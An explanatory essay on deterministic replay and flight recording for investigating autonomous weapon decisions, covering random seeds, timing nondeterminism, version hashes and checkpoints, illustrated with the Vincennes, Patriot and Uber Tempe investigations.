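# Deterministic replay of autonomous weapon decisions: seeds, logs and flight recorders

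## What it means to replay an autonomous decision

Deterministic replay means running recorded software again on recorded inputs so that it makes the same decisions as it did the first time. Programmers developed the technique for debugging. As the 2000 survey *Execution replay and debugging* explained, a program that does several things at once can behave differently on two runs with the same input, and a fault that doesn't recur is hard to find. Investigators of autonomous weapons face the same problem. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets on its own once somebody has activated it, so when it hits the wrong target, investigators have no gunner to interview.

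Suppose a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, arrives over a road junction with orders to attack rocket launchers. There are two trucks at the junction, a rocket launcher to the north and a flatbed carrying drainage pipes to the south. The munition's recognition software scores the northern truck 0.81 for "rocket launcher" and the southern one 0.77. To keep a whole salvo from striking one vehicle, the designers made the software choose at random between two candidates that score within 0.05 of each other. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the southern truck if the number is 0.5 or higher. It draws 0.62, so the munition strikes the flatbed and kills its driver.

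The case is invented but plausible. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes a Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 in which people picked the general area and software picked the final strike point. In April, however, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reported that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had found no full autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield.

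An investigator who wants to replay the choice at the junction needs the last video frames, whatever the software had already concluded about the trucks from earlier frames, the number 0.62, and the exact version of the software that flew. If any of these is missing, her replay may well end with a strike on the northern truck.

### The decision loop

Software of this sort runs in a loop, many times a second. It reads its sensors, updates its picture of the world, chooses, acts and starts again. One pass through the loop looks like this:

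$$(s_{t+1},\ a_t) = F(s_t,\ x_t,\ r_t;\ v)$$

- $s_t$ is the internal state at step $t$: everything the software carries from one moment to the next, such as its running estimate of where each truck is and what it is. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study for the US Defense Department, call this database the world model.
- $x_t$ is the sensor input: video frames, position fixes, any message from an operator, and the moment at which each arrived.
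- $r_t$ is the random draw, here 0.62.
- $v$ is the version of the software and of the recognition model, including settings such as the 0.05 margin. It stands behind the semicolon because it stays fixed for the whole flight. (In a weapon that went on learning after launch, the learned part would belong in $s_t$. Sparrow and colleagues note that the department has expressed interest in such systems.)
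- $a_t$ is the action, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the next pass starts from.

The formula reduces how much an investigator has to store. Starting from one saved state, called a checkpoint, the software can use the recorded $x_t$ and $r_t$ to compute each later state in turn. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugging tool built on this principle. It records whatever crosses a boundary around a program and recomputes everything inside. The paper names "black box" analysis of failures in deployed systems as one use. Replay works if the investigator knows every argument of $F$ and if $F$ always gives the same result for the same arguments. A single wrong value can make the replay incorrect, because the error enters the next state and carries forward into later ones.

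Computers usually get $r_t$ from a pseudorandom generator, a short algorithm that starts from one number, the seed, and computes a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same series, so anyone who has the generator, the seed and the count of earlier draws can recompute the 0.62.

The 0.81 and 0.77 come from a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, the weights, were set by training. For each truck the network ends in one raw number $z_i$ per category (launcher, lorry, car), and a last step commonly turns these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

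$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Unless somebody has checked the scores against real outcomes, a score of 0.77 only ranks a truck against the other candidates. It does not mean that 77 out of 100 trucks with that score are launchers.

A trained neural network with fixed weights does the same calculations on the same frame, so a replay can return the same 0.77 every time, but it won't explain why drainage pipes look like launch tubes. Neural networks are often called non-deterministic. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, described them that way in April 2026, contrasting them with the if-then code of the older Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, where engineers could trace why an input led to an output. That contrast is real, but whether engineers can trace an output is a separate question from whether it repeats. In the same paper, ARI warns that an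 enemy can exploit any machine-learning system whose outputs are a reproducible function of its inputs, and such a system is deterministic by definition.

That leaves $v$. The investigator has to know that the software on her bench is the software that flew. She can check this with a cryptographic hash, a function that reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If the munition logged the hash of its code and weights at launch, she can compare it with the hash of her own copy.

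### Randomness on purpose and by accident

The designers deliberately made the choice between the trucks random. This spreads a salvo across targets, and they might also want it because a predictable weapon is easier to trick. If an enemy knows that the munition always picks the target with the highest score, they can park a decoy that scores slightly higher than the real launcher. This deliberate randomness causes an investigator little trouble if the software logged each draw, which the designers could arrange because they know where every draw happens.

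Incidental nondeterminism is harder, because nobody intended it and perhaps nobody knows about it. Suppose a second run uses the same scene, seed and code, but the last video frame reaches the recognition software a few milliseconds late, after the choice instead of before it. The southern truck then keeps its score from the previous frame, say 0.74. The gap to the northern truck is now 0.07, so the random rule doesn't apply and the munition dives on the launcher.

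Many robots run on ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), which passes messages between separately running programs. Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Behavior, Out of Order* that a ROS 2 application can behave differently across runs and machines on the same inputs. *RSLCPP* (2026) traces this to computation times, transmission delays and scheduling, which change the order in which pieces of the program run. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) describes how earlier researchers found dangerous out-of-order sequences in Autoware.Auto, a driving system built on ROS 2, and removed them by rewriting the components to run deterministically.

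Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, ran the same scenarios repeatedly in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine, and found that vehicles and pedestrians strayed by up to 59 cm from their average path. They considered 1 cm acceptable, and achieved it only when they kept the computer's load at 75% or below and stopped each run at the first collision. Game engines trade repeatability for speed, so the 59 cm figure is weak evidence about any particular weapon, but a weapon's computer also uses scheduling and parallel processing, the causes they discuss. They rule out rounding as a cause provided that the program, hardware, configuration and order of operations stay the same, because the rounding error is then identical in every run, though parallel chips can change the order.

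Incidental nondeterminism is an argument of $F$ that nobody recorded, but engineers can record it. *HyCoR* (Zhou and Tamir, 2021) defines deterministic replay as logging the results of nondeterministic events during the original run and using the log in the later one. These events include interrupts, clock readings, external inputs and, where several processors share memory, the order in which they access it. Zhou and Tamir warn that logging every shared-memory access adds too much overhead without special hardware.

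Engineers can instead remove timing as an input to the decision. Huang and colleagues make every component read its inputs and write its outputs at times fixed in advance, so that an application always behaves the same way for given inputs. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a control layer for AI agents whose decision code may not compare anything with the live system clock. For a weapon, removing timing seems better where the system can still meet its deadlines, because it also makes tests before fielding repeatable.

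### Four levels of reconstruction

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) complains in *NovaFabric* that "replay" covers both running a live model again and rebuilding a past run from stored outputs. The word is even more ambiguous when applied to weapons, because people also use it for watching a video. It helps to separate four levels of replay.

The lowest level of replay is a narrative pieced together from witnesses and fragments. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module in the wreckage with its object-recognition software unencrypted, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). An investigator can use such code to learn what a drone was able to recognise, but not what it did recognise in its last seconds.

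Playback shows recorded data in time order without running the decision software again. The inquiries into the airliner shot down by the cruiser Vincennes and into the Patriot friendly-fire losses used recorded data. The best-known civilian case is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's radar detected her about six seconds before impact. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*, the software spent the next five seconds alternately classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and whenever it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. KQED's *Safety Agency* includes a still from the investigators' playback at 1.3 seconds before impact, when the software had already determined that the car needed emergency braking.

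Sparrow and colleagues, writing before the investigation had finished, could only list possible explanations: the software mistook her for a harmless object, misjudged her position, predicted that she would be clear in time, or detected the hazard and left the braking to the driver. The recorded classifications narrowed that list. But playback can only show what somebody chose to log, not what the car would have done with a steadier classification.

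Bit-exact re-execution runs $F$ again and reproduces every value to the last binary digit. The match must be exact because a tiny difference can cross a threshold in a rule. A gap of 0.0499 between the trucks' scores triggers the random draw, while a gap of 0.0501 does not. Unlike playback, re-execution lets the investigator stop the run anywhere and inspect values that nobody logged, such as which part of the image raised the flatbed's score. It also tests the record. If her run ends at the northern truck, part of the record is missing or altered, or $F$ does not always give the same result from the same inputs. If it ends at the southern truck, that is only weak evidence that the record is sound, because a random choice between two trucks would match half the time, so she should compare the intermediate values as well.

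Some systems called replay stop short of this. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each answer of a language model under a hash of the request and, on replay, serves the stored answer instead of calling the model. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric has a mode that does the same. In tests, it made no live model calls in any of ten scenarios, but only two of ten workloads that used outside tools ran to completion, because replay did not substitute the tools' responses. The equivalent for the munition would be to feed back the stored 0.81 and 0.77 and re-run only the rule for choosing between them. That would check the rule but not the network that gave a load of pipes 0.77.

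A what-if run is a re-execution with one thing changed. The munition strikes the launcher if the draw is changed to 0.31. It also strikes the launcher if the random rule is removed, because 0.81 is higher than 0.77. These runs come closest to showing what the death depended on, but they need the exact re-execution first. If the unchanged run does not reproduce the original, nobody can tell whether a new result comes from the change or from uncontrolled differences in timing. *Faramesh* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, re-evaluating their past requests under a new policy without repeating the actions.

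What-if runs are strictly limited by what was recorded, though. In its own field, *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) counts a replay as supported only when the recorded outputs cover everything that the alternative decision depends on. The outputs recorded at the junction do cover the single choice between the trucks. But once the replayed munition turns north, its camera would see things that the real one never filmed, so we would need a simulator to estimate whether it would have broken off the dive.

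### Who wants a replay

How exact a replay has to be depends on its use. Zhou and Tamir make this point about their own systems, in which a backup server only has to look identical from outside. Testers are among the most demanding users. Sparrow and colleagues stress that testers cannot tell from a bad outcome alone whether perception, reasoning or action selection went wrong, so they need the internal state at each stage, over many runs. Testers also have the easiest conditions, with the hardware on the bench and room for extra instruments.

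A commander has to decide whether to ground the rest of the stock and wants an answer by tomorrow morning. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time across a whole force. Playback may be enough for this decision, together with a few what-if runs on other roads and lorries if someone can do them quickly.

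Accident investigators can take months, and they examine more than the software. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and that inadequate safety risk assessment at Uber contributed. A perfect re-execution of the car's software would have shown neither. Still, investigators want to see the internal decision process where they can. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) sets out a draft standard with a five-step scale for investigators. The scale starts with a device for recording and playback, then adds logs of sensor inputs and actuator outputs, high-level decisions, the reasons for those decisions, and finally tools for visualising the log. No step requires re-execution, so a manufacturer could earn the top mark with a robot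 whose decisions nobody can re-run.

Lawyers have to interpret the investigators' findings and may also want the company's quality records, Winfield and colleagues note. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that they will need to understand how the machine reaches its decisions, which manufacturers may regard as proprietary. Re-execution makes disputes over proprietary information worse, because the other side's expert can examine a log on its own but needs the software and the weights to run the decision again.

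## What recorded data showed in the Vincennes and Patriot investigations

Investigators of automated air-defence incidents have mostly worked by playback, comparing recorded data with what the crew remembered. They did this after the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. They had much less evidence when Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, failed in 1991. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. People and software shared the decision in each case, so investigators needed a record of both.

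### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off during the fight from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain believed he was firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards him.

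The Vincennes's Aegis combat system recorded data from its radar, command and weapons computers on magnetic tape. Analysts at a naval laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, copied everything except a fraction of one non-critical tape and could then follow the airliner second by second. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led, compares this data with the crew's testimony. Times below are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

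| Time | On the data tapes | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 ft; transponder mode III, code 6760 | Mode III, code 6675 |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft; mode III only | Mode II, code 1100, so an F-14 |
| 06:52 | 25 miles, 8,400 ft, climbing | 12,000 ft, then a descent between 25 and 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| 06:54:00 | 12 miles, 12,370 ft, 380 knots, climbing | 7,800 ft, 445 knots, descending |
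| 06:54:22 (launch) | 10 miles, 12,950 ft | Between 6,000 and 8,000 ft |
| 06:54:43 (impact) | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | 7,000 or 7,800 ft, at 6 miles |

The tapes showed that the airliner climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it, and that it was 3.4 miles from the centre line of an airway 20 miles wide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*, Pentagon officials had first said that it was as much as 5 miles outside its corridor, but they were already backing away from that claim when the tapes reached Dahlgren.

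The ship's Aegis equipment had needed a repair in early June, and a faulty radar would have put faulty values on the tape. The investigators therefore needed evidence that didn't come from the radar. The airliner's transponder had been broadcasting its own altitude, which also rose steadily and reached 12,900 feet just before impact. That is 600 feet below the radar's figure, a difference too small to change the conclusion that the aircraft was climbing. Officers on the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, had also watched the aircraft climb.

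Other ships supplied no data tapes, so the evidence from the USS Sides was testimony. The British frigate Beaver provided its recordings of the radio warnings. Investigators asked Iran for the airliner's flight recorder through diplomatic channels but didn't get it. Anyone planning for an investigation should assume that the other side's recorder will be unavailable, and arrange in advance for friendly units to save their own recordings.

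### How the crew came to see an F-14

A warship identifies aircraft by sending a radio query, which an aircraft's transponder answers in one or more modes, each with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use mode III. Mode II is military, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner with it. The Vincennes crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s answered in mode II with code 1100. At about 06:50 the identification supervisor reported seeing that code on a separate indicator at his console, and within a minute the crew was describing the contact to headquarters as an F-14.

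The tapes contain no mode II reply for the airliner. They show that the supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His indicator picked up replies only from a range that he had to set by hand, and that range did not move with the target. As the airliner flew towards the ship, the indicator was still picking up replies from the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground could have sent one. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had matched a stray reply to the wrong aircraft. Nobody could verify which aircraft sent it. The tapes also couldn't confirm that the code had appeared on the indicator at all, because replies shown there did not always enter the recorded track data.

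This good investigation depended on recorded operator inputs. With only the radar track, the investigators would have known that the supervisor was wrong but would have had little idea why.

Analysts could also date one of the false memories, because the tape recorded times to the second. The supervisor of the ship's air controllers remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and 6 miles. It did pass through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell toward the sea. The ship's report later that day said the aircraft was at 7,800 feet and descending when the crew engaged it. Much of the rest of the timeline was less precise, and the U.S. Department of Defense report warns that some of its times are estimates and some events may be out of order.

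### What the tapes could not settle

The ship also recorded its outside radio channels, on which crew members read out the airliner's altitude as they warned it off: 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 at 06:51, then 9,000 and 10,000 at 06:52. So the control room was displaying correct, rising altitudes, and operators were reading them aloud, between one and two minutes before the captain turned the firing key at 06:54:05. One of these channels also picked up the sound of the missiles leaving. Because the launch also appears on the data tape, an analyst can use it to align the two recordings.

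The captain heard about the supposed descent on internal circuits 15 and 16, and neither is on the investigators' list of recorded channels. The tactical information coordinator made most of those reports, although his display would have shown a steady climb. Fogarty offered two explanations. The coordinator may have called out only ranges, which fall as an aircraft approaches, and his listeners took them for altitudes, or he may have misread his screen and swapped the two. Navy medical staff suggested that stress had led him to distort the data unconsciously to fit the attack he expected. A recording of circuit 15 would probably have eliminated at least one of these explanations. Without it, the investigation could not satisfactorily reconcile the crew's belief with the data, as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conceded in his review of the report.

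The first mention of an F-14 has the same problem. Several people remembered hearing it from the ship's signals-intelligence room, but the operator there denied saying it.

The console records were also uneven. Analysts recovered detailed records of button presses at many consoles. One operator asked more than 20 times for permission to light up the target with a guidance radar, while the officer who had to complete the authorisation kept pressing "engage" when the system was prompting him to select a weapon. He pressed the right button three seconds after the captain had turned the key. But analysts could extract no data from the display system used by the captain, his tactical action officer and his air-warfare adviser. Their large screens couldn't show live altitude. The captain could have read it from a small display at his seat, though he habitually left that display to others, or heard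 it on the internal circuits. Investigators had no recording of the small display or the circuits.

Even a complete copy of every screen would not have shown what the crew believed. The air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude available on his console and testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Investigators can use a recorder to establish what information a display offered, and a button press to show that somebody acted on it. They have to ask the person himself what he believed, preferably soon afterwards and before he has discussed it with the rest of the watch.

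The Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474, then adopted 4131 when its system correctly recognised that the Sides was reporting the same aircraft under that number. At 06:51 the British destroyer Manchester sent out the discarded number, 4474, for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. A minute later one of the Vincennes's fire-control operators selected 4474 for five seconds. Fogarty ruled out a crossover because the data link never attached 4131 to two aircraft at once. That excludes a computer error, but someone could still have remembered the old number, called it up and read off the wrong aircraft's details. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and the Vincennes reported the airliner's speed as 445 when it was really about 380. The investigation report doesn't connect the two figures, and the match may be a coincidence. Recordings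 from the senior officers' consoles would show whether any of them had looked up 4474.

The tapes also did not show how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought it unlikely that this one item would have changed the decision. They had the same data but disagreed about what the captain would have done with a correct altitude, and nobody can rerun a person's decision with one input changed.

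The analysts also recovered the automatic rules that were switched on that morning. One labelled tracks as assumed enemies if they exceeded 1,150 knots, three times the airliner's speed. A crew member had instead labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" by hand, following a standing order that covered every track originating in Iran. Crist directed that the order be corrected. Saving only the software's settings would have missed this order, which was on paper. For an autonomous weapon, the equivalent is the mission order and whatever the operator typed in to carry it out. The record should include both, with the time each took effect.

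### Patriot in 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the area did not fire. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

The computer counted tenths of a second since start-up as a whole number. To predict where a Scud would appear next, it had to convert that count into seconds, which means multiplying by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. The figures in GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) imply an error of about 0.000000095 seconds per count. After $h$ hours of running, the clock was therefore wrong by

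$$\Delta t \approx h \times 36{,}000 \times 9.5\times10^{-8}\ \text{seconds}$$

The clock error came to about a third of a second after 100 hours. The radar looked for the Scud only inside a small predicted region, called the range gate, and at a Scud's speed an error of that size moved the gate by 687 metres. Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the shift reached 137 metres, which took about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

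Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Portable recorders were available, but US commanders chose not to use them because they thought a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so the Army could have calculated from this measurement that the system would fail at about 20 hours. It corrected the software but didn't make that calculation. It assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long, and on 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike.

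The most important recording in the Patriot case came from batteries operated by another army in another country. Investigators could explain the failure at Dhahran without a recording from there because the fault was deterministic, so the error could be calculated from the code and the running time. GAO's staff read the program and some of its machine instructions, and they checked the Army's correction by doing the key calculations themselves.

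If a recorder at Dhahran had saved every radar return from the Scud but not the clock count, an investigator who replayed the returns through the same software on a freshly started computer would have seen Patriot track the Scud correctly. The running time was part of the system's internal state, though the designers are unlikely to have thought of it as something that influenced a decision. The investigator would also have needed the software version that the battery was running. This was not necessarily the newest release, because the Army changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict and delivery took days.

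The commanders' reason for leaving the recorders off is understandable, because a battery that shuts down during an attack is worse than one that leaves no data. But crews will unplug a recorder they don't trust, so it has to be shown to be unable to disturb the weapon, and it should be built into the weapon and tested with it.

Because of the missing data, the Army also could not prove how well Patriot had worked. Patriot's project manager claimed success against 70% of the Scuds. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for about 9% of launches. Another 16% of engagements had weaker support, such as radar data showing that the Patriot had come close. The remaining engagements lacked enough evidence to judge, so these figures do not show that Patriot hit only a quarter of its targets. In April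 1992, GAO had told Congress that the two main documents behind the 70% figure did not support it. Some computer data from attempted intercepts did exist, and reviews of it raised serious new doubts about the system, according to *Scud War, Round Three* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

With so little official data, critics used television footage. Theodore Postol, a professor of science, technology and national security policy, concluded that Patriot had not destroyed a single Scud warhead. According to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), he relied heavily on 140 videos by television crews. News footage is poor evidence for this because a Scud at 3,750 miles an hour travels about 56 metres between frames at 30 frames a second, so a camera could easily miss the interception. The debris was also ambiguous, because some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged broke up in flight and landed with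 dud warheads. A weapon's own log has a similar limit. It can show that the weapon reached the aim point, but investigators need evidence from after the strike to tell whether it worked or hit what the software had identified as the target.

### The friendly-fire losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot had the opposite problem and fired at aircraft it should not have. On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

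Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry in 2004. The board found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of being fitted to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended towards its airfield. Checking that finding requires the recorded track and the exact thresholds loaded in the battery that night. The board also thought that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the soldiers had waited, but no recording could confirm this because the aircraft never completed its approach.

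The board had no firm evidence that the Tornado's transponder answered a query at any point in the flight. It inferred that the most likely reason was a power failure, which could have happened without triggering a cockpit warning. A log at the battery can show that no reply arrived, but not whether the transponder had failed, the reply was lost or the aircraft never received the query, so investigators need records from both the battery and the aircraft. They also need to know which data links were working. The battery was still waiting for its own communications equipment and relied on a neighbouring unit to connect to headquarters, so the soldiers saw less of the surrounding air traffic than they should have.

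On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The American investigation concluded that Patriot had misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. It criticised unreliable identification of friendly aircraft, poor sharing of the air picture between units, and a heavily automated way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. The summary covers the whole campaign and doesn't reconstruct either engagement.

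Neither the British summary nor the task force's includes the tracks or console logs. The summaries show that the software misclassified both aircraft, but not how close each came to the threshold, what was on the soldiers' screens, or whether a slightly narrower rule would have prevented the shootdowns. The Vincennes report has gaps and redacted names, but it gives outsiders far more to check.

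## Choosing what to record: inputs, state, timing and versions

Engineers can easily overlook a value like Patriot's running time, but a fixed procedure prevents most such omissions. They draw a boundary around the software they want to replay, list and record everything that crosses it, and let the replay recompute the rest.

### The recording boundary

PX4's *System-wide Replay* describes how to choose what to log on an open-source drone autopilot. The engineer picks the modules to replay, finds every message those modules receive, and logs them all at full rate. To replay the whole autopilot, she has to log the sensors, the radio controller, external commands and whatever the software reads from its file system.

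If the boundary encloses only the rule that chose between the two trucks, the recording takes a few bytes but leaves out the recognition software. Drawing the boundary around the whole flight computer means recording raw video, which takes far more storage. The extra storage seems worthwhile for a weapon, because misrecognition is one of the first things an investigator will suspect.

Some processing will still happen outside the boundary. The Uber car in the Tempe crash carried a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a unit from the lidar's manufacturer did the first processing of the lidar data. A recording that starts after such processing can't reproduce the unit's errors.

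For the munition, the list might look like this:

| What crosses the boundary | At the road junction | Possible result if the record lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Every video frame and position fix | Nobody can recompute the scores |
| Operator commands | A message, early in the flight, that widened the search area to include the junction | The replayed munition ignores both trucks |
| Network messages | Another munition's report that it is attacking the northern truck | The software chooses as if it were alone |
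| Clock readings | The time at which the software checked whether the last frame was too old to use | A frame that was fresh in flight counts as stale |
| Thread and message order | Whether the last frame reached the recognition software before the choice | The gap between the scores is 0.07 instead of 0.04 |
| Random draws | 0.62 | The replay picks the northern truck |
| Hardware faults | A camera restart, a memory error | The replay runs as if the hardware had been healthy |

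Hardware faults are the hardest to record because they can change the system's internal state without sending a message. Software can log restarts, missed deadlines and the memory errors that the hardware reports. If a bit flips unnoticed, the log has no entry for it, and the investigator sees only that the replay differs from the recorded outputs for no apparent reason.

A replay needs every frame that the software used, so a video that keeps one frame in ten is enough for playback but not for replay. PX4 reports gaps in the log during a replay and warns that they harm the result. The log has to show whether a missing frame reached the software. If it didn't, the replay should leave it out too. If the software used the frame and only the recorder missed it, an exact replay is no longer possible.

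Software also may not use every message it receives. *Retriever* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for programming robots in which one module runs twice a second and takes the latest frame from a camera that delivers 30 a second. An investigator would need to know which of the about 15 frames delivered between runs the module took. The framework therefore promises deterministic replay only if the log records the inputs each module used, when it ran and released its results, and any random outputs.

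Recorded inputs must not mix with live ones during a replay, so PX4 lets only the replay module publish the recorded messages and silently discards the same messages from any other source. PX4 allows each message one absolute timestamp, which the replay shifts by a constant to match the current clock. Any other time in the message has to be relative to that timestamp, because the replay doesn't shift it. The documentation still describes time handling as "an open point", so a PX4 replay may not be bit-exact.

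### The version manifest

Recorded inputs are of little use without the software that originally processed them. A manifest is a list of every file that can influence a decision, with the cryptographic hash of each. For the munition it would cover:

- the program, with its libraries, operating system and drivers
- the weights of the recognition model
- the configuration, including the 0.05 margin that triggers a random choice
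- the map, with any areas that the munition must not attack
- the rules of engagement, which are a commander's instructions on when forces may attack
- the hardware model, the sensors' own software and their calibration

The software can apply only the part of the rules of engagement that somebody has turned into data, such as a search area, a time window, a list of target types and a minimum score. The manifest should include hashes of this data and the written order it came from. An investigator can then check the data against the order, in case the error was made when someone typed it in.

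The NTSB identified the Tempe car's software as version 2018.071.3p1 and noted that the sensors were last calibrated on 13 March, five days before the crash. Recording these details is good practice, but a version name is reliable only if the company keeps it up to date. An engineer can change a line of code and forget to change the name, whereas a hash of the code would change automatically.

Settings can also change in flight. PX4 logs these changes and applies each one at the right moment in the replay, so the manifest only needs to describe the settings at launch. The manifest should also record the log format. ArduPilot is another open-source autopilot, and its documentation page *Testing with Replay* requires the replay code to use the same log structure as the firmware that recorded the flight.

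A hash identifies a file but can't restore it, so somebody has to keep the files. Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, linked every source data file in her robot experiments to its SHA-256 hash. But her code repository was private when she wrote the paper, and the version she describes lacked the scripts and raw results for the main experiments. Outsiders therefore had the hashes but couldn't repeat the work. Armies keep munitions in storage for years, and by the time one hits the wrong target, its manufacturer may have lost the compiler or gone out of business. A buyer should ask for a deposit of all the listed files, the tools that built them and a few working flight computers.

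### Checkpoints

Suppose the munition flew for 20 minutes, the operator widened the search area three minutes after launch, and the log retains only the last two minutes of the flight. If an investigator restarts the software and feeds in the surviving inputs, it will ignore both trucks because its search area still excludes the junction. The recorded inputs are correct, but $F$ also depends on the state $s_t$, and the restarted software has the wrong state.

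Some of the internal state would correct itself. A navigation filter that starts with a poor position estimate improves it with each new fix, though the estimate may take a long time to match the original exactly. The search area and a count of time since start-up, like Patriot's, would stay wrong.

A checkpoint solves this as follows:

1. Between two passes through the decision loop, the software copies its internal state and notes the number of the next input message.
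2. The software carries on, and the recorder logs each input.
3. The investigator loads the last checkpoint before the moment that interests her and feeds in the inputs from the noted number onwards.
4. When her replay reaches the next checkpoint, she compares the recomputed state with the saved one. A match is good evidence that the record between them is complete. A mismatch tells her which interval to search for the error.

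The interval between checkpoints trades storage against replay time. If the inputs take up $R$ bytes per second, the state takes up $S$ bytes and the software saves it every $T$ seconds, then

$$\text{bytes recorded per second} = R + \frac{S}{T}$$

and the investigator has to replay up to $T$ seconds before she reaches the moment she wants. With a state of 40 megabytes, a checkpoint every 10 seconds adds 4 megabytes per second to the log, and one every 100 seconds adds 0.4.

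I would set a weapon's checkpoint interval by how much of the recording can be replayed, rather than by how long an accident investigator must wait, since an investigator can easily wait 100 seconds. Recorders often use a ring buffer, storage of fixed size in which new data overwrite the oldest, and inputs from before the first surviving checkpoint cannot be replayed. If the buffer holds the last 120 seconds and checkpoints are 100 seconds apart, the only surviving checkpoint may be just 20 seconds before impact. With checkpoints every 10 seconds, at least 110 seconds can be replayed.

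Software made of many separate tasks needs more care, because each task saves its state at a different time. Huselius, Thane and Sundmark (2003), in *Availability Guarantee for Deterministic Replay Starting Points in Real-Time Systems*, explain that a replay can start only where the log contains both a saved task state and a matching entry for what the processor was running at that moment. If all records share one queue, a burst of frequent entries can push out the rare ones needed to start a replay. They proposed a memory manager that always keeps at least one complete checkpoint per queue, but had not yet tested it.

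For a weapon with a short flight, the simplest checkpoint is the moment of power-up. The documentation tells users to log from boot if they want to replay PX4's navigation filter. The recorder then has to keep the inputs of the whole flight and anything the software loaded from storage at startup.

### Why message order matters

Suppose the munition is tracking a truck at 100 metres along a road. If a new detection lies within 5 metres of an existing track, the tracking software moves the nearest track halfway towards it. Otherwise, the software starts a new track. Two messages now arrive almost together. The radar puts the truck at 104 metres, and the camera puts it at 106.

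| | Radar message first | Camera message first |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 104 is 4 m from track A, so A moves to 102 | 106 is 6 m from track A, so track B starts at 106 |
| Second message | 106 is 4 m from track A, so A moves to 104 | 104 is nearer to track B, so B moves to 105 |
| Result | One truck, at 104 m | Two trucks, at 100 m and 105 m |

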